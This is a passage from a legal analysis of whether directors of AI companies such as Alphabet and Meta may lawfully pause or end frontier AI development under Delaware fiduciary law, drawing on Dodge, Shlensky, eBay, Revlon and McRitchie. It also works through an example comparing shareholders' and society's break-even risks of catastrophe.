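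Mark Roe, writing in 2021, doubted that Ford was being charitable. He argued that Ford was protecting a near-monopoly, which required a huge new factory and workers content enough to stay out of unions. Ford could hardly explain that in open court, where his workers and customers would hear it. Rhee also thinks the judges deliberately misdescribed Ford's motives. If either is right, the best-known statement about altruistic directors comes from a case in which the director was not acting altruistically.

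The debate has limited importance for a Delaware company, because a 1919 Michigan ruling does not bind the Court of Chancery however it is read. The sentence is only persuasive authority there, and it would be most damaging to a director who testified as Ford did.

### Wrigley Field without lights

Half a century after *Dodge*, a minority shareholder of the Chicago Cubs tried to use it against another dominant owner, Philip Wrigley, who was president of the company that ran the team and owned about 80 percent of its stock. The company was incorporated in Delaware, but the shareholder sued in Illinois, and the Illinois Appellate Court drew on rulings from both states.

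By 1966, nineteen of the twenty major league teams played home games at night, and 932 of that season's 1,620 games took place under lights, but Wrigley Field had no lights. The Cubs had lost money on baseball every year from 1961 to 1965, and in all but one of those years they drew far smaller crowds at home than away. The White Sox, also in Chicago, attracted about as many people as the Cubs on weekends but many more on weeknights. William Shlensky, a shareholder, argued that the company could easily borrow the money for lights and would soon earn it back. He asked for damages and for an order that the directors install lights and schedule night games.

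That second request makes the case especially useful here, because Shlensky wanted a judge to make a company enter a line of business that its directors had refused. A shareholder who asked for an order to restart a training run would want much the same. The Dodges wanted a court to stop a company from doing something, and eBay later asked a court to undo three measures.

According to the complaint, Wrigley thought baseball was a "daytime sport" and feared that night games would damage the surrounding neighbourhood. He had allegedly admitted that he did not care whether the Cubs would gain financially, and said he would accept night games if somebody built a new stadium elsewhere in Chicago. The other directors allegedly knew this and went along with him.

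The trial court dismissed the complaint before hearing any evidence, and the appeal court agreed. Its judges were not satisfied that Wrigley's motives ran against the company's interests. They suggested that fans might stay away from a park in a poor neighbourhood, and that the company had a long-run interest in the value of its property. They stressed that the decision was for directors to make, and that judging whether it was correct was beyond their "jurisdiction and ability".

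The Illinois judges did not find that Wrigley had ever thought about property values, only that a director could have. This approach is generous to directors and resembles how Delaware courts look for any rational business purpose when the business judgment rule applies. But Delaware's modern definition of bad faith includes acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, which might make an allegation like Shlensky's more dangerous to directors today. The Illinois judges also resolved doubts about the complaint against Shlensky, as their procedure then required, whereas a Delaware judge deciding whether to dismiss a case draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour.

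Shlensky had relied on *Dodge*. The judges replied that the Michigan court had also looked for fraud or a breach of good faith, and had let Ford's expansion go ahead. They set a test slightly easier for shareholders to meet than the one Wrigley's lawyers proposed. A shareholder need not prove fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, but the directors' conduct must at least border on one of them.

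The court's second reason for dismissal was that Shlensky had not properly alleged any harm to the company. He estimated the extra revenue from night games and the cost of installing lights, but not the cost of running and maintaining them or any other expense of playing at night. He never alleged that the other nineteen teams made money from their night games. His own figures also suggested that the Cubs' losses did not depend on attendance alone, because the team drew smaller crowds in 1962 than in 1961 yet lost considerably less money.

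### Stopping while competitors continue

The court also rejected the argument that a careful board would have copied its rivals. It held that directors do not have to follow other companies in their field, even when their own company is losing money. It reasoned that shareholders elect directors for their own judgment, and that "mere failure to 'follow the crowd'" is not negligence.

This is probably the most helpful passage in any of the three cases for a board that halts frontier AI work while competitors continue. A shareholder suing that board would naturally point to the competitors' newer models, customers and share prices. Under *Shlensky*, a shareholder who offered only that comparison would probably lose. The shareholder would also need to allege that continuing would have left the company better off after all its costs, which are enormous for AI companies. At Meta, which launched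 its first frontier model only in 2026, a shareholder would struggle to show that the next model would pay for itself.

Alphabet's shareholders could offer better evidence than Shlensky did. Google Cloud already makes large profits, which management attributes partly to business AI services, so a complaint could cite actual profits, as Shlensky's did not. The shareholders would still have to separate the newest models' contribution from that of chip sales and rented computing. Their evidence will get stronger if competitors begin to publish clear profits from frontier models.

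The Cubs were also declining to start something, at the cost of some lights and some ticket sales. A company that ended frontier development would be giving up a business on which it had already spent tens of billions of dollars. Nothing in the Illinois opinion turns on that difference, and in Delaware a deliberate decision either way counts as a business decision. Still, judges are human, and it would be surprising if the sums made no impression on them. The argument would be easiest for a delayed release or a paused training run, since the board could resume and would have lost only time. (Wrigley Field did get its lights in 1988, some years after the Wrigley family had sold the team.)

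*Shlensky* is only persuasive authority outside Illinois, as *Dodge* is outside Michigan. Lawyers usually look to *eBay v. Newmark*, the Craigslist case, for Delaware law on directors who turn down money.

### Craigslist's three defences

In 2007 Craigslist was the most used classified advertising site in the United States and had about 34 employees. It charged for job advertisements in some cities and for apartment listings in New York, and everything else was free. Craig Newmark, its founder, owned 42.6 percent of the stock, James Buckmaster, its chief executive, owned 29 percent, and eBay owned 28.4 percent. eBay had bought its stake in 2004 from Phillip Knowlton, a third shareholder who had been pressing the other two to charge for more of the site. It paid $32 million, half of which went to Newmark and Buckmaster.

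eBay had hoped to acquire the whole company. Newmark and Buckmaster kept turning down its proposals, and in June 2007 it launched a competing site, Kijiji, in the United States. Its contract with them allowed this at a price. eBay lost its veto over various corporate decisions, while its shares in Craigslist became freely saleable. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake, and Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, replied that she could not imagine parting with it. The two men then spent six months with their lawyers and, on 1 January 2008, adopted three measures against eBay without telling it beforehand.

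After a nine-day trial, Chandler judged each measure under a different standard of review, which sets how closely a court examines a board's decision.

The first measure was a staggered board, so only one of the three seats came up for election each year. eBay had previously been able to elect a director by concentrating all its votes on one candidate, but that works only if several seats are open at once. eBay argued that the staggered board was self-dealing and adopted in bad faith. Chandler disagreed, because Delaware law doesn't entitle a minority shareholder to a seat, and Newmark and Buckmaster had gained no money from the change. He applied the business judgment rule and found that keeping a competitor out of confidential board discussions was a rational purpose. He upheld the staggered board even though they could have achieved this in other ways.

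The second was a rights plan, a takeover defence that dilutes anyone who buys more than a set share of the stock. Craigslist's plan would take effect if eBay bought another 0.01 percent of the company or if any outsider reached 15 percent, so eBay could no longer sell its whole stake to one buyer. Chandler reviewed the plan under enhanced scrutiny, which requires directors to show that they had a proper purpose and responded reasonably.

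Newmark and Buckmaster said they were protecting Craigslist's culture of public service. They feared that after their deaths eBay might buy shares from their heirs and start charging for everything. In an earlier case about the magazine publisher Time, Delaware's courts had accepted that directors might defend a distinctive company culture against a takeover. Chandler cited one of the critics of that idea, Joel Friedlander, whose 1996 article was subtitled *Time Culture as Illegal Fiction*. Chandler thought Newmark, Buckmaster and their witnesses had adopted the word "culture" because it had worked for Time. He wrote that giving things away to attract business is a sales tactic.

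He cancelled the plan, finding that the two men had really adopted it to punish eBay for competing with them. The plan would not have served their stated purpose anyway, because they could preserve the site's character for as long as they controlled it, whoever held the other 28.4 percent.

The third measure offered every shareholder one new share for every five on which they gave Craigslist a right of first refusal, the right to match any outside offer. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted, giving up almost nothing because they had already granted each other first refusal. eBay would have given up its freedom to sell. It declined, and its holding fell to 24.9 percent, just below the 25 percent it would have needed to elect one of the three directors even without the staggered board. Because Newmark and Buckmaster had issued the shares as directors and also received them, Chandler applied entire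 fairness. He found the price unfair to eBay and cancelled the share issue too.

He awarded no damages, and he refused to make the directors pay eBay's legal fees because he believed both men had honestly thought their measures were lawful.

### What eBay left alone

None of the seven counts in eBay's complaint challenged Craigslist's refusal to charge more. Three challenged the three measures, two alleged that the share issue violated Delaware's corporation statute, and the other two, about agreements to cover the directors' legal costs, had failed earlier. eBay did mind the lost income, and in an internal presentation from 2004 it described Craigslist's "tremendous untapped monetization potential". But eBay never asked a judge to make the site charge for anything, so no court has decided whether Newmark and Buckmaster were entitled to run it as they did.

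This matters because people often cite the case as a ruling that Delaware companies must maximise profit. Chandler came close to saying so. He held that Newmark and Buckmaster had to promote the company's value for the benefit of its shareholders because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken millions of dollars from eBay. He wrote, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He could not accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of such a company.

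A few pages earlier, however, he had written that under the business judgment rule the court "will not question rational judgments" about how helping other people ultimately helps shareholders. His examples were charitable gifts, higher wages and promoting a particular company culture. This apparently lets directors do quite a lot for others.

The standard of review explains how the two passages fit together. Chandler rejected the policy of not maximising value "for the purposes of implementing the Rights Plan", where the directors had to prove that their purpose was proper. They made no serious attempt to show that the free listings made Craigslist more profitable. Buckmaster had testified that the public-service mission was the basis of the company's success, but that was not enough to meet the burden of proof. Under the business judgment rule, eBay would have had to prove that there was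 no rational link between the free listings and profit, and it would probably have lost. Chandler himself saw a possible link, since the free listings drew the users whom employers and New York estate agents paid to reach.

A shareholder suing over a halt could still make a good argument from the stronger passage. If directors may not defend a strategy that openly rejects shareholder wealth, the shareholder could say, then the strategy itself must be a breach of duty. Chandler's remark about "Inc." isn't confined to rights plans, and the duty he described applies to every decision a board makes. The directors could reply that a court may be unwilling to enforce a duty that exists, and that a deferential court may never hear enough evidence to find a breach. Neither reply helps directors who announce that they are stopping at the shareholders' expense. Zuckerberg's post about the delay of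 Muse, which mentioned liability and agents that people won't use, was much safer in this respect than anything the Craigslist directors said about their site.

The facts of the case also limit how widely the ruling applies. Craigslist had three shareholders, and Chandler knew of no earlier Delaware ruling on a rights plan at a private company with so few. An investor who dislikes a halt at Alphabet can sell the stock the same day, whereas eBay held a large block in a private company whose other owners had made that block harder to sell. Chandler also disbelieved the directors' explanation. He would have faced a harder question if he had found that Newmark and Buckmaster sincerely wanted to protect a public service and had responded proportionately.

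### Motive and standard of review

| Case and court | Motive | Decision attacked | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dodge*, Michigan Supreme Court, 1919 | Ford admitted wanting to share the benefits of the business with workers and buyers | Refusal to pay a special dividend | Abuse of discretion or breach of good faith | Court ordered $19.3 million |
| *Dodge* | The same | New factory and smelter | The same | Allowed |
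| *Shlensky*, Illinois Appellate Court, 1968 | Wrigley allegedly admitted that he did not care about the financial gain | Refusal to play at night | Conduct at least bordering on fraud, illegality or conflict of interest | Suit dismissed |
| *eBay*, Delaware Court of Chancery, 2010 | Newmark and Buckmaster believed that Craigslist should not pursue shareholder wealth | Staggered board | Business judgment | Allowed |
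| *eBay* | The same, and a wish to punish eBay | Rights plan | Enhanced scrutiny | Cancelled |
| *eBay* | A wish to control who owned the company | Share issue | Entire fairness | Cancelled |

Ford, Newmark and Buckmaster each won on some points and lost on others, although their views about profit stayed the same. The outcome depended on the decision being challenged. The courts intervened when controlling owners kept surplus cash from minority shareholders, made the minority's shares harder to sell or diluted its holding. They did not interfere with Ford's factory expansion or car prices, or with Wrigley's refusal to install lights at Wrigley Field.

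Motive still mattered somewhat, mainly through the burden of proof. To defeat the staggered board, eBay had to prove bad faith and could not. On the rights plan, the directors had to prove a good purpose, and they lost because of their evident resentment of eBay. Nobody scrutinized Wrigley's motives, because his case ended before anyone could question him under oath. If he had testified at trial as Ford did, the judges would have found it harder to supply business reasons for him.

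All three companies had one or two dominant owners, so the cases match Alphabet and Meta more closely than Microsoft. None of the owners was closing a business that had already absorbed much of the company's money. With those reservations, a shareholder would probably do better to challenge a measure that accompanied a halt than the halt itself. Promising targets would include new shares for a founder or a rights plan meant to keep out a buyer who might restart the work. The decision to stop training would look more like Wrigley's refusal to install lights, and the court dismissed the claim over that refusal before trial.

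## May a board stop in order to protect people who are not its shareholders?

Delaware law lets directors spend the company's money, or give up profits, to protect other people if they honestly expect shareholders to benefit eventually. Most safety halts could meet that condition, because a company whose product injures the public usually suffers too. Directors would be legally vulnerable if they thought the danger fell almost entirely on outsiders, stopped anyway, and admitted that shareholders would never recover the money. The closest rulings to this situation concern the sale of a cosmetics company, charitable gifts and, most recently, Meta's social networks.

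### What directors may do for outsiders

In 1985 Ronald Perelman's company, Pantry Pride, tried to buy the cosmetics company Revlon against the wishes of Revlon's board. As one of their defences, the directors swapped ten million Revlon shares for notes, a form of company debt. The terms of the notes restricted what Revlon could borrow or sell. When the directors later agreed to sell Revlon to an investment firm, Forstmann Little, and to lift those restrictions, the price of the notes fell from around 100 to 87.50 and angry holders telephoned a director. The board then accepted $57.25 a share from Forstmann, which promised to support the price of the notes. In return Forstmann got terms that would have blocked Pantry Pride's bid, although Pantry Pride later offered $58 a share.

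The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings*, Moore (1986) wrote for the court that a board may take other groups into account only if there is "some rationally related benefit accruing to the stockholders". He found no such benefit, because the noteholders already had their contract and, once the board had put the company up for sale, its shareholders could gain nothing from its lenders' goodwill.

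As long as a company expects to stay in business, its directors can satisfy this condition quite easily. In *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, Miller (2023) takes a very strict view of directors' duties but accepts that a company may give departing workers more severance pay than it owes them if the board thinks this will help it recruit and keep good people. By the same reasoning, a board may pay for the safety of strangers if it thinks that accidents would cost the company more later, or that customers prefer a careful supplier.

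Miller traces both the rule and its exception to nineteenth-century English cases. In *Hutton v. West Cork Railway* (1883), the court would not let a company that was winding up make payments it did not owe. Such a company has no future business through which it could recoup the payments. A board that halted frontier work but meant to keep the company going would not have this problem, though a board that had decided to sell the whole company would.

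Directors may also wait a long time for the benefit. In 1989 Time's directors went ahead with their plan to combine with Warner Communications although Paramount had offered Time's shareholders a large sum in cash. In *Paramount v. Time* the Delaware Supreme Court let them do it, and said that directors should choose the company's best course "without regard to a fixed investment horizon". Whether an expense pays off in the long run depends on forecasts of income, how far ahead the board looks, and how heavily it discounts future income. Miller, despite his strictness, says that courts give directors great deference on such matters.

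### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, wanted the law to require more than this. He sued Meta's nine directors, including Mark Zuckerberg, because he thought the way Meta made its money damaged everything else its shareholders owned.

McRitchie's complaint drew on internal documents that a whistleblower leaked and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. Meta's researchers had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Staff had warned that an algorithm change meant to keep people using Facebook had made the site "an angrier place". The board pointed to the $5 billion Meta had spent on safety, and McRitchie replied that the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

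McRitchie argued that Meta's directors, who owe duties to "stockholders", must serve them as owners of the whole market. Institutional investors held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and most of them spread their money across the whole stock market, so their returns depend much more on the economy than on any one company. If Meta earns an extra dollar by doing two dollars of damage elsewhere, these shareholders end up poorer. McRitchie also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest because so much of their own wealth was in Meta stock. On that theory, they would have had to prove that Meta's entire business model was fair.

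Economists call the two dollars of damage a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, used the example of a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a more expensive, cleaner one. The owners keep all the savings from the dirty process but bear only a little of the pollution, so they do better by polluting. Externalities can also be positive. A company's research can benefit other businesses that never pay for it, so companies tend to do too little research. Frontier AI work plausibly has both kinds of effect.

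Laster, the judge who later decided the Market Basket case, dismissed the suit in April 2024. He held that Delaware directors owe firm-specific duties, meaning they must serve shareholders as investors in that one company. He remarked that the point was so basic that no Delaware court had needed to say it.

No earlier ruling stated the principle, so Laster inferred it from what judges had done. Most of the Revlon shareholders who received notes had probably kept some of their shares, yet the Supreme Court had not allowed the directors to help them as noteholders. In *Riblet Products v. Nagy* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a chief executive who owned 15 percent of his company could not use his rights as a shareholder to challenge his dismissal by the majority owners. Delaware judges have also reviewed many mergers without asking whether the seller's shareholders owned stock in the buyer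 too, although a low price would hardly have hurt those who did. Judges usually treat a director's shareholding as a reason to trust him, while McRitchie saw it as a conflict.

McRitchie also argued, as a fallback, that the law should change, at least for companies large enough to affect the whole economy. Laster replied that a trial judge could not overturn Supreme Court decisions, and that the proposal was also flawed. He relied on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who have pointed out that what is good for a portfolio may be bad for the public. An investor who owns shares in several competitors may profit when they all produce less and charge more. The same objection would apply to AI. An index fund that owned shares in every AI company might welcome a slowdown that kept prices high, even if it made no one safer.

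Laster took the problem of externalities seriously but thought that legislatures should deal with it. He was following Leo Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, who had argued that society should expect companies to pursue profit and should restrain them with strong regulation. Delaware contributes by treating directors who knowingly break the law for profit as disloyal, even if the company earns more than it pays in fines. Laster doubted that Delaware could do much more through its corporate law, because it is one small state and companies that disliked its social policies could incorporate elsewhere.

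### Does the ruling stop directors from weighing public harm?

McRitchie wanted the court to make directors weigh the harm their companies do to the economy. Laster refused, but he called the idea that directors must ignore such harm a caricature of the law. He wrote that a company that seriously damages society becomes a pariah, and its directors cannot then build lasting value for its shareholders. He said that directors "can and should" consider effects on the economy and society when they judge what is good for the company. Meta's board would be following this advice if it paused a training run because it feared that an accident would turn governments and users against Meta.

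Laster's reasoning is much less helpful to directors who weigh public harm for its own sake. He wrote that a board may consider other people's interests only as a means to the company's long-term value. Meta's directors had relied on the company's exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Laster answered that if McRitchie had been right about their duties, the clause would not have saved them, because directors who deliberately pursue the wrong objective have conceivably acted in bad faith. He then held that Meta's long-term value was the right objective. It seems to follow that directors who knowingly put the world's safety above the company's value would be pursuing the wrong objective, and that the clause might not protect them. This is an inference, because Laster was not judging a board that had done so.

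Two scholars whom Laster discussed were more optimistic. Jeffrey Gordon thought the business judgment rule would protect directors who made decisions with diversified investors in mind. John Coffee made a similar argument and added that exculpation clauses would protect independent directors who could give credible reasons. Laster reported these views without saying whether he agreed that directors would be protected. Gordon and Coffee are probably right about a board that can also explain how the company benefits. If the board offers no such explanation, Laster's remark about bad faith weighs against Coffee's argument.

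Meta's directors would also find it hard to explain halting frontier work purely for humanity's sake, because they defeated McRitchie's suit by arguing that Delaware law *requires* them to run Meta for the benefit of its own shareholders. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a summary by the firm that defended them, advises that courts will firmly protect directors who consider all material information and believe in good faith that they are serving their own company's shareholders.

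### Three reasons a board might record

If Alphabet's board voted to end frontier development, the legal risk would depend heavily on the reasons recorded in the minutes and on whether the directors believed them.

Alphabet's board might write that an accident, a stolen model or a regulatory crackdown would cost the company more than the work was worth. The business judgment rule would protect a decision to stop for that reason, unless the directors were careless or had a conflict of interest. The rule would apply even if the public stood to gain far more than Alphabet did, because courts do not compare the two benefits.

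The benefit to the company can be quite speculative. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), directors used the company's right to buy back retired executives' shares for $162.46 each, shortly before the sale of a business that would bring in about $700 a share. This left the other shareholders $60 million better off, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed the retirees no duty to hold back. In a footnote to *McRitchie*, Laster added that the directors could just as properly have let the retirees keep their shares, if they believed that employees would work harder for a company that treated its retirees well. The rule would have protected either choice. On that view, directors may give up $60 million of shareholders' money in the hope of better morale, and a board that stops a dangerous project in the hope of avoiding lawsuits has at least as good a reason.

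The board might instead write that Alphabet would be worth more in ten or twenty years without frontier AI. It would then rely on *Paramount v. Time*, and the rule would protect a decision made for this reason too. Laster has written that the makers of buggy whips would have acted loyally if they had sold out before the motor car arrived, so loyalty to a company's long-run value does not oblige directors to keep every business going. The directors would need to explain where the value would come from. They might argue that Alphabet could license other companies' models or earn more by investing its capital elsewhere.

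The board might instead write that stopping would permanently lose shareholders a great deal of money, but that continuing would be wrong. This is the reason that puts the directors at legal risk, because it appears to fall within the Disney ruling's definition of bad faith. Miller defines good faith as a sincere purpose of maximising value for shareholders within the law. Directors who recorded that they expected no benefit for shareholders would be admitting that they lacked that purpose.

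The directors would still have arguments. The Revlon board was not acting out of altruism, since the trial court found that it had helped the noteholders because it feared they would sue. It was also selling the company, whereas Alphabet would carry on. In *Dodge* and *eBay*, the judges strongly condemned selfless motives but did not overturn the underlying choice to earn less. Even so, a Delaware court would probably call the halt bad faith if the directors stood by what they had written. The relevant statements in *Revlon* and *McRitchie* support that conclusion, and neither suggests an exception for very good causes.

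Strine said in an earlier case that Delaware "does not charter law breakers", so a board that stopped because continuing would be illegal would be doing its duty, however much the shareholders lost.

Many directors would have mixed motives. A director might care most about the public and also honestly believe that stopping would benefit Alphabet. That belief is the one the *Aronson* presumption requires, and her concern for the public would not make her disloyal. However, a board moved only by conscience might invent a business reason for the minutes, and the directors' emails could then show that it was false.

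### A worked example

A simple calculation with assumed figures shows when the interests of shareholders and the public differ. Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion and would give up $200 billion by ending frontier development. If it continues, there is some chance of a catastrophe that would cost society $100 trillion and make the company worthless. Suppose also that halting would eliminate that risk.

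Halting pays when the expected loss that it prevents is greater than what it costs. The break-even chance of catastrophe is therefore:

cost of halting ÷ (loss in a catastrophe × share of the risk that halting removes)

The break-even chance of disaster is 6.7 percent for the company ($200 billion divided by $3 trillion) and 0.2 percent for society ($200 billion divided by $100 trillion). If the chance is 1 percent, continuing costs shareholders an expected $30 billion, much less than the $200 billion they would give up by stopping, but it costs society an expected $1 trillion. At that chance, a board would stop only if it also considered people who are not shareholders.

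The two figures differ because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Even if courts made the company pay for all the damage, it would run out of money after paying $3 trillion, or 3 percent of the harm. The rest would fall on other people, as the factory's pollution does.

The calculation is much worse for a company that stops alone, because the catastrophe may still happen if its rivals continue. If the halt removes only a tenth of the risk, both thresholds rise tenfold.

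| Assumed case | Halting pays the company if the chance of catastrophe is above | Halting pays society if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt costing $200bn that removes all the risk | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| The same halt while rivals continue, removing a tenth of the risk | 67% | 2% |
| Pause costing $5bn to fix a fault, removing a tenth of the risk | 1.7% | 0.05% |

Few directors could claim to believe that catastrophe was 67 percent likely, so a board that stopped alone could hardly use the risk of catastrophe to justify a permanent halt to shareholders. It would need more ordinary reasons, such as lawsuits, lost customers or poor returns on its spending. The argument from public benefit is also weaker when one company stops alone. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, a halt that removed a tenth of the risk would save society an expected $100 billion but cost $200 billion. If the rivals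 all agreed to stop, the lower thresholds would apply again, but the companies would risk antitrust claims like the one that subscribers brought in September 2026.

A pause looks better than a permanent halt on every measure. It costs far less, so directors can justify it by shareholders' interests alone, even if they estimate the danger to be modest.

McRitchie's rule would have brought the company's threshold much closer to society's. Suppose the catastrophe would also cut the value of all listed companies by $50 trillion. An investor who owned a slice of each would want this company to halt once the chance of catastrophe passed 0.4 percent, again assuming that halting removed all the risk. The investor's threshold might be even lower, because some of the $200 billion the company lost by halting would go to rivals whose shares the investor also held.

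The example is crude because it counts the company's lost profits as society's only cost and leaves out the benefits customers would have had from better AI. It also ignores smaller accidents, which are much more likely than a catastrophe and could cost the company a large part of its value while costing society far less than $100 trillion.

The business judgment rule protects any informed, honest and rational belief that a halt serves the company, so no court would do this calculation itself. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, and honest directors may reach very different figures. A board that sincerely put the chance at 10 percent, and thought its own halt would remove the risk, could stop for its shareholders' sake alone, because the expected loss of $300 billion exceeds the $200 billion cost of halting. The rule would protect its directors even if every expert testifying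 for the suing shareholder thought 1 percent more reasonable.

The gap matters for directors whose estimate falls between the two thresholds, so that they believe stopping is right for the world but bad for the company. Delaware law requires them to put the company first. They could continue, find a cheaper precaution that benefits the company by more than it costs, or resign. If they stopped, they would be relying on shareholders being unable to prove that they had believed stopping was bad for the company.

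### Strine, Elhauge and Bainbridge

Scholars have argued for decades over whether directors may sacrifice profit for the public good. Strine says they may not. In a 2015 article that Laster quotes, he wrote that directors "must make stockholder welfare their sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He thought advocates of corporate social responsibility were pretending that the law gave directors more freedom to serve other interests than it does. If people wanted companies to behave better, he argued, they should pass laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment.

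Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, took the opposite view in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), arguing that managers have always had some legal discretion to give up profit for the public's sake. A court that defers to business judgment cannot tell a sacrifice of profit from an investment in goodwill, so managers who are free to make the investment are, in practice, also free to make the sacrifice. Elhauge also thought this discretion desirable, because managers feel social and moral pressure to behave decently, while scattered shareholders barely know what their company is doing.

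Strine and Elhauge are partly answering different questions. Delaware judges distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies to what they did. Strine's statement is about conduct, while Elhauge's argument relies on the standard of review. They would probably agree that Alphabet's directors would win if they stopped for mixed reasons and could point to a plausible benefit for the company. They would disagree about directors who openly accepted a permanent loss. Elhauge would say the law gives directors that discretion, and Strine would say they had admitted a breach.

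Strine has much the stronger argument about what Delaware law currently is. Miller lists a long line of Delaware judges who have endorsed the same rule, and says that a lawyer who told directors otherwise would be committing malpractice. He suggests that the professors' dispute persists because they are arguing about what the law ought to be. Bainbridge (2022), in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, likewise defends the sentence about shareholders' profit in *Dodge* against Lynn Stout's criticism, and concludes that the case was good law in 1919 and still is. But the existence of the duty does not settle how often a court would enforce it. Elhauge's point is hard to answer here, because directors who keep quiet about a sacrifice, or who sincerely see some benefit in it, will seldom lose.

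Politicians in both parties have criticized the rule that directors must put shareholders first. Bainbridge notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed making boards of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue consider everyone their decisions affect. He also quotes Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, who complained that the pursuit of shareholder wealth lets companies ignore the harm they do to the economy and society. Strine's view has also shifted, and in 2021 he wrote that corporations had used their power to weaken the regulation he had once relied on. He still thought directors must seek to advance shareholders' interests, but he urged them to use their wide discretion to respect everyone else as well. An AI company's board that took his advice could stop a dangerous project, so long as it also saw some benefit to shareholders in stopping.

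### Does the size of the sacrifice matter?

Delaware's corporation statute expressly allows companies to give to charity. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a shareholder challenged a gift of company stock worth about half a million dollars for a camp for underprivileged boys. The Court of Chancery upheld the gift as reasonable, guided by federal tax law, which then let companies deduct gifts of up to 5 percent of their income. Laster reads the case as another application of the usual rule, since the directors rationally believed that the gift would help the company.

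The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, was more permissive in its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1994). The *Principles* made profit and shareholder gain a company's objective. But they would also let a company devote a reasonable amount of resources to public welfare, and take account of ethical considerations that people reasonably regard as appropriate to responsible business, even if doing so did not raise its profits. The ethics provision, which does not limit the amount of resources, is the best support a board could find for stopping because continuing would be wrong. But the *Principles* are not law in Delaware, and a Delaware judge would have to reconcile them with *Revlon*.

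A permanent halt would be far too large if treated as a gift. At the rate of its third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's revenue is about $510 billion a year, and five percent of that is roughly $25 billion. The *Theodora* guideline would suggest less, because the old tax limit applied to income, which is smaller than revenue. A sacrifice of $200 billion would therefore be at least eight times the suggested amount. A delayed release, or a training run paused for a few weeks, might well cost no more than a generous programme of donations.

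But stopping a line of work is a business decision rather than a gift, and the business judgment rule does not limit what such decisions may cost. The Michigan judges left Henry Ford's price cut alone, although it cost the equivalent of most of a year's profit. The cost of a halt would matter mainly as evidence of the directors' motives. If a board gave up $5 billion to avoid a scandal, most judges would believe that it was acting for the company. If it gave up $200 billion for the same stated reason, a shareholder's lawyer would ask the directors what scandal could cost that much, and they would need an answer that they had actually believed when they voted.

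## When would a court examine a halt more closely?

In the situations covered so far, the shareholder has to prove what the directors were thinking. Delaware courts shift the burden of proof to the directors when a decision-maker gains something that other shareholders do not, when a board fends off a bidder or a challenge at an election, and when the company is for sale. A halt by itself falls into none of these categories. The burden could shift, however, if a decision-maker gains such a benefit from the halt, or if the directors fend off a bidder or an election challenge to protect it.

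Judges developed enhanced scrutiny, the middle standard of review, in the 1980s for situations that could subtly bias even independent directors and in which the directors had also interfered with shareholders' own rights, such as the right to sell their stock or elect a board (Laster, 2024, *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*). Shareholders have no such right to decide whether a training run continues.

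### A director with a stake in a rival

Suppose Alphabet's board ends frontier development, and one director's investment fund owns a tenth of a rival developer that will gain the customers Alphabet loses. The director gains while Alphabet's other shareholders lose, which is an ordinary conflict of interest. Microsoft's own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic don't create this conflict, because every Microsoft shareholder benefits from them in proportion to their shares.

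The whole board can lose the rule's protection if one conflicted director dominates the others or hides an interest that they would have wanted to know about. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten nominees for the board, seven of them independent. Two of those seven, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, lead investment firms. Venture investors often hold stakes in many young technology companies, so a careful chair would ask all the directors what they own in rival developers and keep anyone with a large holding out of the vote.

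If a conflict tainted the decision, the directors would have to prove entire fairness, a test that fits a halt awkwardly because a halt has no price and no counterparty. A court would probably ask whether a board without the conflict might have made the same choice. The directors' sincere belief that the halt was fair would not be enough. In *Sears Hometown*, the controlling shareholder, Edward Lampert, believed that he was buying out the other shareholders on fair terms, but Laster found the price too low and awarded them $18.3 million plus interest.

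### The safe harbours in section 144

Since 2025, companies have had an easier way to deal with conflicts. In *Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court had held that entire fairness applied to any deal that gave a controlling shareholder a special benefit, unless both an independent committee and the other shareholders approved it. Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the concern that followed among companies. The legislature responded by amending section 144 of the corporation statute. A transaction that benefits a controlling shareholder is now safe from both damages and court orders if it meets any one of these conditions:

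1. A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with express power to negotiate the transaction and to reject it, approves it in good faith and without gross negligence.
2. The transaction depends on a vote of the disinterested shareholders, and a majority of the votes they cast are in favour.
3. The transaction is fair to the company and its shareholders.

A controlling shareholder who takes the company private still needs both the committee and the vote, or must prove fairness.

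The voting condition is easier to meet than it used to be. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) explains that the old rule required a majority of all the disinterested shares, including those whose owners never voted. At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, shareholders with 91.3 percent of the votes took part. If the founders, who hold 52.7 percent, voted all their shares, the other shareholders used about 82 percent of their votes. At that turnout, approval would take about 41 percent of all the outside shareholders' votes, instead of just over half under the old rule.

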